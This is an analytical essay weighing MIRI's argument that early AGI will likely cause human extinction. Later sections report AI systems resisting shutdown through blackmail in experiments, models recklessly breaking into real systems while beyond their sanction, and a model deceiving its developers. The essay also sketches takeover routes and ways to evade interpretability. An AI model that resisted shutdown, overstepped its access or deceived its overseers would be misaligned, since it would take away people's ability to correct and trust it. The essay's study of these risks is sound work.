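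The most optimistic commenter saw language models as distilled human thought, and therefore less alien than actual aliens. A critic replied that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data without thinking like a human. The optimist conceded that two systems with the same picture of the world could still want different things and kill each other. But human writing also contains plans and value judgments, so developers can influence what a system values by choosing its training data.

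Pope's argument is the stronger one here. In the toy calculation, a 20-bit difference in length changes the odds by a factor of about a million, so calling the draw "random" is almost uninformative without knowing the weighting. But the weighting in real systems may still be unfavourable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies and, when Thorstad asked, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that training on human data gives a model's plans some human scruples. It is weak evidence about what a much stronger system would do, especially when nobody has pointed out the horrifying option.

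### Does the danger need an agent?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called Bensinger's framing "terrible" for explaining the basics. Ngo worried about agents that try to achieve goals, and objected that Bensinger had described this central concern as a misconception. A commenter Bensinger calls John defended the framing, saying that instrumental convergence is a property of *problems*. If having more resources makes a task easier, it does so for anyone who attempts the task, regardless of how they work internally. People often miss this, and John thought an introduction should start with such a common misunderstanding.

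John is right about where convergence comes from, but that doesn't settle which plans an AI will choose. The doubts about the random draw depended on whether the AI maximizes its chance of success or accepts a plan that is good enough. A system that always seeks more certainty is pursuing a goal in exactly the sense that worries Ngo. Bensinger's argument would be hard to make without assuming that the AI has goals, though it doesn't have to assume self-awareness or human-like desires.

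He did use goals in the May post, because he was writing for a different audience. Its first premise says that STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will, as a strong default, want to kill everyone if they can. He supports it with two claims:

- **1a:** STEM-level AGIs will by default behave as if they had goals, choosing outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states.
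- **1b:** For most goals, the useful strategies include gaining power and resources and, given a cheap and reliable opportunity, killing all humans.

Bensinger sets a low bar for having a goal. A system can have several goals, or goals that change over time, and it needn't have any model of itself. The goal might emerge from several systems working together, with humans passing messages between them. He contrasts such goal-directed behavior with that of the sphex, a wasp famous for repeating a fixed routine regardless of the results.

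### Does science require goals?

Bensinger argues for 1a partly on the grounds that hard science involves getting many things right in sequence, and that aiming at an outcome is a fairly simple way to do this. Evolution unintentionally produced brains that both do science and pursue goals. He also thinks that if a system has to be strategic about its own thoughts to do science, it will be difficult to keep it from being strategic about the outside world.

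In late 2022, one AI safety researcher had a similar hunch that an AI able to produce new science would become goal-directed and aware of its situation. After a project on such models, the researcher couldn't say why an experiment should require agency when following a recipe doesn't, and concluded that science probably isn't computationally special. This weakens the idea that science in particular makes a system pursue goals. But cooking takes some planning too, so perhaps any long practical task encourages a system to pursue goals. The researcher also admitted underestimating the danger of scientific output itself, which is close to Bensinger's original point about plans.

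Bensinger also cites coherence arguments, which hold that a system will sometimes waste resources if it doesn't act as if it had consistent goals. Developers, and the system itself, would then have a reason to remove the inconsistency. The usual objection is that these arguments assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

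Suppose you prefer job A to job A−, the same job with slightly lower pay, but have no preference between either of them and a very different job B. You might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. You can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option you have already turned down, even though no single scale of value describes your preferences. On such a scale, B would have to score the same as both A and A−, but A would have to score higher than A−.

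Avoiding waste therefore doesn't force an AI to maximize a single score. This removes one argument for 1a but doesn't refute it, because an AI can steer toward outcomes without anything close to a complete ranking of them. The point matters more for 1b, since a system with no preference about when people shut it down, for example, might have no reason to resist. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce such a system.

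### What random desires imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out how much we can predict about an AI that has goals when we don't know what they are. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly drawn desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random score, independent of the others and with the same average. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

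In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is gardening. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average of its possible outcomes' random scores, so it tends to fall near the middle, while a certain outcome can be extremely good or bad. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected score of an act has a standard deviation of σ√(ΣP²), where the P's are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is σ for a certain outcome and σ/2 for four equally likely ones.

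Other biases appear when choices come in sequence. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If her current desires give the three possible outcomes random scores with the same distribution, keeping them is better two times in three, because two of the three outcomes are available only if she keeps them. She also tends to keep her options open. If she sees one of ten prizes each day, and taking one ends the game, there is a 90% chance on the first day that the best is still to come, so she will probably wait.

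Gallow found no general bias toward survival, resources or technology, and concluded that assuming random desires gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default. An agent that prefers to keep its options open may still risk its life. Sia would often play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave her another choice and the safe option ended the game.

A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that the models contain no actions like acquiring resources or technology, so they can't show that Sia wouldn't take such actions. The commenter proposed a world with a million time steps in which early investments give more control later, and expected most random desires to favour investing. This is a strong objection to the results about single choices, since instrumental convergence is about preparing for later choices. Gallow's prize game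 gives the objection some support, because with a million prizes instead of ten, Sia would be almost certain to wait.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three degrees of convergence for instrumental goals. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to pursue it as not, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pursue it than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. Bensinger's argument depends on something close to absolute convergence. Gallow's prize game suggests that power could be close to absolutely convergent if gaining it opened up enormously many valuable options and meant giving up little. Whether killing everyone would meet those conditions depends on the AI's circumstances. A system that relied on people to run its power stations, for instance, would have a good reason to keep them alive.

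Even goal preservation, the best-supported item on Bostrom's list, is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly argues that the safety concern remains despite such critiques, but that they change what the evidence has to show.

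Thorstad points out that agents may not pursue power even when it would be useful to them, and that they can pursue it without disempowering humanity. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Bensinger also says that his argument needs catastrophic convergence, not just the ordinary kind. He would answer the bank example by saying that 1b covers only goals that place no special value on human welfare. That makes 1b easier to defend, but the argument then depends heavily on his separate premise that AI won't value human survival.

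### Forgetting what you know about the system

A critic of MIRI's 2025 introduction to the extinction risk gave the name "diagnostic dilution" to an error that would affect both of Bensinger's versions. The error is to replace a specific fact with a vaguer one that it implies, then estimate the probability of an outcome from the vaguer fact alone. For instance, the number of children someone has is a whole number that fits in 32 bits. Most such numbers are over a million, but it would be silly to conclude that the person probably has over a million children.

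The critic's main example is an AI that builds football stadiums. Building one involves contracts, permits and concrete, and none of that work requires killing anyone. The AI would look goal-directed, because it must plan and overcome obstacles to finish the stadium. But the critic argues that even if most possible goal-directed agents would eliminate humans, it doesn't follow that this one would.

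Both judgments can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of possible goal-directed systems would kill everyone, but only 10% of stadium builders would. The harmless 90% of stadium builders must be among the harmless 1% of all goal-directed systems, so stadium builders can make up at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, of the total. The critic thought this condition was easy to meet, because agents that do any particular useful task are a tiny share of all imaginable agents.

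Defenders replied that a stadium is too easy an example, since humans already build them. They added that an AI that wanted to maximize a stadium's income forever might well find it useful to take over the world economy. The critic answered that this replaces a *task* the AI completes with a *goal* it pursues without limit, which is the step in dispute. Another defender argued that developers can't directly specify an AI that only builds stadiums. They get a system that looked like one in training but may behave differently afterwards.

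The critic is right about the gap, and the random-plan thought experiment has the same one. Bensinger asks what would happen if all we knew about a plan was that it would succeed, but we would know much more about a real AI's plan, including how developers trained the system and how it behaved on earlier tasks. He tries to show with his third and fourth reasons that this extra knowledge wouldn't be reassuring, so his argument depends mostly on them.

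The critic suggested that MIRI could close the gap by hypothesizing that systems which learn to complete long tasks also pick up the traits of goal-pursuers in general. Experiments by Anthropic provide a little evidence for this. Models facing shutdown fairly often chose blackmail when their instructions told them to put their goal above everything else, and newer models seemed more prone to it. The critic considered this weak support because the instructions had asked for single-mindedness. Stronger evidence would be systems that became ruthless through training on long, ordinary projects, without being told to put the goal first.

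## Do Bensinger's premises add up to human extinction?

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, the May post, Bensinger sets out five premises. In plain words, they are:

1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. Without such a breakthrough, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
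3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early STEM-level AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to.
4. If it is very likely that neither breakthrough will come before the invention of STEM-level AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. It is very likely that neither breakthrough will come first.

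Bensinger concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of the invention, and he counts AGI as invented once a developer correctly sees that it could have a working system within a year. Premises 1 to 3 cover what an AI without regard for people would want, whether it would have any regard for them, and what it could do. Premise 4 links the other premises, and premise 5 rules out the exceptions.

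### How strong is a strong default?

Bensinger qualifies each of premises 1 to 3 with "as a strong default", without giving a number. He thought premise 4 was fairly obvious, but he foresaw that someone might grant him three strong defaults and still deny that together they make extinction very likely. He said he could then switch to probabilities, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. But that stipulation makes premises 1 to 3 harder to defend, because you then have to be much surer of them than the phrase suggests.

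Suppose premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 95% each it is about 81%, and at 70% it is about 24%. To be 90% sure of all four together, you would have to be about 97.4% sure of each of the four.

The premises probably aren't independent. If alignment turns out to be easier than Bensinger thinks, premises 1 and 2 could easily both be false. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 60%, if no two are ever false at once, to 90%, if all four are always true or false together.

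Even the correct figure would be a lower bound on the risk, because it covers only one route to disaster. Bensinger points out that premise 5 is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough could come and still not be enough. People might also use AGI to destroy the world on purpose. If there were still a 20% chance of extinction when at least one of the four premises was false, the total in the 90% example would rise from 66% to about 72%.

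In the April post he argues more generally that many paths lead to disaster for every one that leads to a very good future. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who says that you can't give yourself even odds in a lottery just because you will either win or lose. Bensinger doesn't consider this decisive, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once. But NASA can test its parts and learn from its failures, and he doubts that AI developers will be able to do the same with the systems that matter most.

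### Could careful developers make it safe?

In two parts of premise 1, Bensinger claims that STEM-level AGIs will have goals and that most goals favour gaining power. Together these imply that careless developers will build dangerous systems. In a third part, 1c, he makes the much stronger claim that the most careful developers will fail too, if their AI is powerful enough for a pivotal act. He thinks they can't avoid this by giving the AI a more modest task, because nobody has found one that is clearly safe and would still save the world. The pivotal acts he has in mind often involve advanced nanotechnology. He also thinks people could pause AI development indefinitely if they could run a thousand copies of their top researchers at a thousand times human speed.

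One safeguard would be corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people inspect it, correct it and shut it down. MIRI researchers tried but failed to define an agent that would accept shutdown without actively seeking it. Such an agent is hard to define because an AI can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so almost any task, even fetching coffee, gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

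Bensinger is no more hopeful about the alternatives. Developers could train an AI to stop thinking whenever it approached a dangerous topic, but they don't know how to specify which topics are dangerous. They could limit how hard it tries, but such a system might build a stronger one to do the work. They could give it no outputs and look for discoveries inside its network. But unless they understood nearly everything they saw, the AI might learn where they were looking and use that to influence them.

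One commenter on the May post thought a capable AI would hold back by itself because it would know that alignment is hard and that its stated goal therefore only approximated what its creators wanted. Bensinger replied that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet people don't treat maximizing their descendants as their true goal. The commenter answered that evolution never wanted anything, but people who believe a creator made them for a purpose try to work out what that purpose was. Some of them do, but many people know what their parents wanted and ignore it.

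Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has a more promising objection. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a reply to MIRI's introduction to the extinction risk, he argues that corrigibility looks unnatural only because MIRI combined it with goals that conflict with it. He prefers a proposal by Max Harms that avoids giving the AI any such goals. A roughly corrigible AI would then help its developers correct their mistakes, so they wouldn't need to get everything right the first time. This deals with the coffee problem, but developers would still have to give the system the goal of corrigibility, which is the kind of difficulty premise 2 describes.

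Bensinger uses "full value loading" to mean getting an AI to share all our core values. He considers it close to impossible with the first STEM-level AGIs, because human values have many parts and leaving one out could ruin the future. Developers might aim only to give an AI goals sufficient for safety, meaning enough of human morality to do ambitious things without destroying the world. He expects this to fail too, because people can't foresee every hazard and an AI that pursues a goal very hard will magnify small differences between what they said and what they meant. Understanding ethics well doesn't make an AI safe, because an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still find it useful to understand people.

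Several of the ten reasons in the April post support premise 2. Researchers don't know how to do alignment, and Bensinger wrote in 2023 that they didn't seem to have a much better idea than ten years earlier (reason 6). Complex software goes wrong in dozens of ways its makers didn't expect, and robust versions arrive long after fragile ones (7). Developers can reward behaviour that looks right but can't design what happens inside a neural network, and they can't use real examples of an AI killing people to train it not to (9). If an AI were developing nanotechnology, they couldn't look inside it and verify that it was thinking only about one particular room, or that it was unable to think about humans (10).

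A commenter on another of Bensinger's posts, *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, thought that developers had already solved the part of alignment that matters, because they train models on human ratings of their answers and the mathematics guarantees convergence on what the raters want. Someone replied that this is trial and error, which with a superhuman AI means correcting it only after it has killed everybody. The reply is right about the main point, because convergence in training is evidence of how a model will behave in situations like those in training, and the worry is about new ones.

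Events in 2026 provide some evidence. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

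This is moderately strong evidence for premise 2, especially reason 9. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its researchers couldn't find a single root cause. One type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But in a simulated repeat, two newer models were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. Developers can evidently make models safer by finding and correcting faults, at least while the faults are survivable.

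The incidents are weaker evidence for premise 1. One model looked for money and login details that would help with its task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt at concealment. The exercises were also about hacking, so the models had instructions to attack. Pursuing a task too narrowly can do serious harm, but it is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

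OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that it tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. This also supports premise 2, since OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to build a deceptive model. But the company caught the problem and shelved the model. MIRI had warned against taking comfort from such cases in *The Problem* (2025), the introduction that McCluskey was answering. It argued that the first AIs to try deceiving their evaluators will be bad at it, so catching them is little evidence that anyone will catch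 their successors.

### Would it be able to kill everyone?

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to overcome all opposition and control the future. In premise 3, Bensinger claims that some early developers will be able to build STEM-level AGIs capable of gaining this advantage, that many others will soon be able to as well, and that some of them will build such systems. He points out that other groups matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in less than ten years, and that plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly.

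Bensinger cites an argument that the main bottleneck to gaining power is high-quality thinking. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins to order, so an AI that had mastered protein folding might use them to make tiny machines of its own. It could get money anonymously online and hire people to do physical work without meeting them. *The Problem* describes, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking, although slow experiments would keep them from turning all of it into technology.

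One critic accepted that an AI might improve itself overnight but doubted that thinking alone would give it a decisive lead. The critic expected each extra bit of thinking to add less, partly because experiments are slow. Another commenter replied that nanotechnology was only a lower bound on what such an AI could use, and that it's hard to say what would count as evidence about technology nobody has built. That is true, but the lack of evidence affects both sides and makes 97% confidence in premise 3 difficult to justify.

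Another critic thought an unaligned AI would by default be indifferent to people rather than want to kill them. Before it could kill everyone without endangering itself, it would have to be confident that it could replace all the human activity that keeps it running. The critic suggested calling a system that could do this "World-System-Designing-level AGI", a much higher bar than STEM-level AGI.

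Bensinger expects an AI to kill everyone only if it sees a reliable way to do so that uses few resources. A very powerful AI's indifference wouldn't protect people, and *The Problem* compares humanity to crabgrass at a construction site. To the suggestion that an AI would keep people around to trade with, MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

These replies address an AI's indifference to humans much better than its dependence on them. An AI that still needed people to run its chip factories would harm itself by killing everyone. It might therefore be able to defeat humanity years before it could do without human industry, in which case loss of control would come well before extinction. That delay could easily be longer than Bensinger's five years.

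Bensinger also considered whether other AIs might prevent the disaster. He tentatively guessed that there wouldn't be many STEM-level AGIs before one could destroy the world, but thought having many would make little difference. He argued that AIs that didn't value human survival would have no reason to protect people from the strongest one, and he expected them to cooperate if none could kill everyone alone. But an AI that still relied on human industry would have a strong reason to protect people, and AIs with different goals might trust each other no more than they trusted humans.

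### Does the outcome depend on society?

In support of premise 5, Bensinger wrote in the April post that STEM-level AGI could well be five or fifteen years away and probably wasn't fifty (reason 5). If it were 200 years away, he would have been optimistic. He also thought neither machine-learning researchers nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously (reason 8), and that most of those who were somewhat concerned wanted experimental proof of danger before worrying.

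The researcher Stefan Schubert noticed that nine of the ten reasons were about AI and only one was about society's response. He thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction, because anyone predicting what will happen has to give society's response a lot of weight. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, suspected that MIRI's case was more about sociology than computer science. The case assumes that people won't react in time or coordinate, and it seemed overconfident to him because sociology isn't predictable.

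Schubert offered a simple argument that he thought many people would make. Whether there is a catastrophe depends on how society responds. That response is uncertain, so the catastrophe is uncertain too, and its probability can't be very high.

Bensinger agreed that there was a tension, and said uncertainty about society was one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. He had another, plausibly larger reason: nobody knows exactly how hard alignment is, so someone could come up with a brilliant approach tomorrow. But he didn't think either possibility was likely to save us. He allowed that people might panic and ban things, which might delay superintelligence by five or even twenty years. If it came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect a catastrophe, because people would still have to align it and stop others from misusing it.

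He also said his argument needed only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. If each company had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 92%. With five companies, it would be about 23%. So the claim is weak only if the technology spreads widely, and a society could lower the risk considerably by keeping the number of developers small.

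Schubert's conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. If only five of a hundred equally likely responses would work, you could have no idea which one society will choose and still be 95% sure of disaster. The disagreement is therefore about how many would work, which depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Bensinger himself says we don't know exactly how hard it is.

### The case restated for superintelligence

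*The Problem*, which Bensinger mostly wrote, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe, comes closer to the distinction Schubert wanted. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response soon. The estimate is now conditional on society failing to respond, instead of the argument taking that failure as a premise. MIRI proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, starting with an "off switch", meaning the systems needed to shut down frontier AI projects, such as tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a few monitored sites.

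The essay also doesn't use the STEM-level threshold. MIRI argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Premise 3 becomes much easier to defend, because a superintelligence is by definition better than people at science and war, and the argument doesn't depend on a five-year window. But the argument is less relevant to any system that exists now, unless such systems quickly lead to superintelligence.

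MIRI argues that testing can't settle whether a superintelligence is safe. Watching someone play a board game when they know you're watching won't show you whether they would abuse great power. Anthropic met a mild form of this problem when it repeated the worst incident in simulation. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for real situations.

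McCluskey agrees with Bensinger that human ability is not a ceiling for AI and that an off switch is the most urgent policy task. But he is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas needed for alignment, and thinks much of the remaining work is to pick out the good ones and combine them. He also expects people to defend themselves against dangerous AI through persuasion and negotiation, with AI's help, rather than through a pivotal act such as melting all the world's AI chips. That defense should require less capable AI than a pivotal act would, and so be possible sooner.

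McCluskey also expects stopping to become easier as AI approaches human level. An AI about as capable as Elon Musk might warn its developers against building a smarter one, if only because it couldn't trust the smarter one's goals. He is about 85% confident that, before any AI can conquer the world, one will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons. He concludes that the valid parts of MIRI's case justify being half as concerned as MIRI is.

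His 70% seems high, given that in 2026 Anthropic still called it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave in use. He also doubts that AI companies will make the right choices even if the right ideas exist. His expectation that people would become more willing to slow down has held up better. In its September assessment, Anthropic supported pacing frontier AI development in a coordinated, verifiable way. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026).

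Reason 8 is therefore out of date, at least for these companies. But premise 5 is about a breakthrough in global coordination, and nothing so far qualifies. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is very weak evidence against the premise. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web (November 2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

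The pacing proposals are somewhat stronger evidence, because they come from companies that would have to obey the limits. But they are only proposals, and the companies disagree about what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic published its own figures and offered to collaborate, but its co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence than either proposal, because one company can hold back one model without any coordination, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

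Any agreement may already be too late to make premise 5 false. The premise concerns breakthroughs before STEM-level AGI is invented, and under the machinery definition it has probably been invented already, without such a breakthrough. But premises 1 to 3 hold only in the absence of breakthroughs, and one that came two or three years after the invention could still prevent the catastrophe. Bensinger's argument is therefore missing a premise, that no sufficient breakthrough will come between the invention and the disaster. The longer takeoff lasts, the harder that is to assume.
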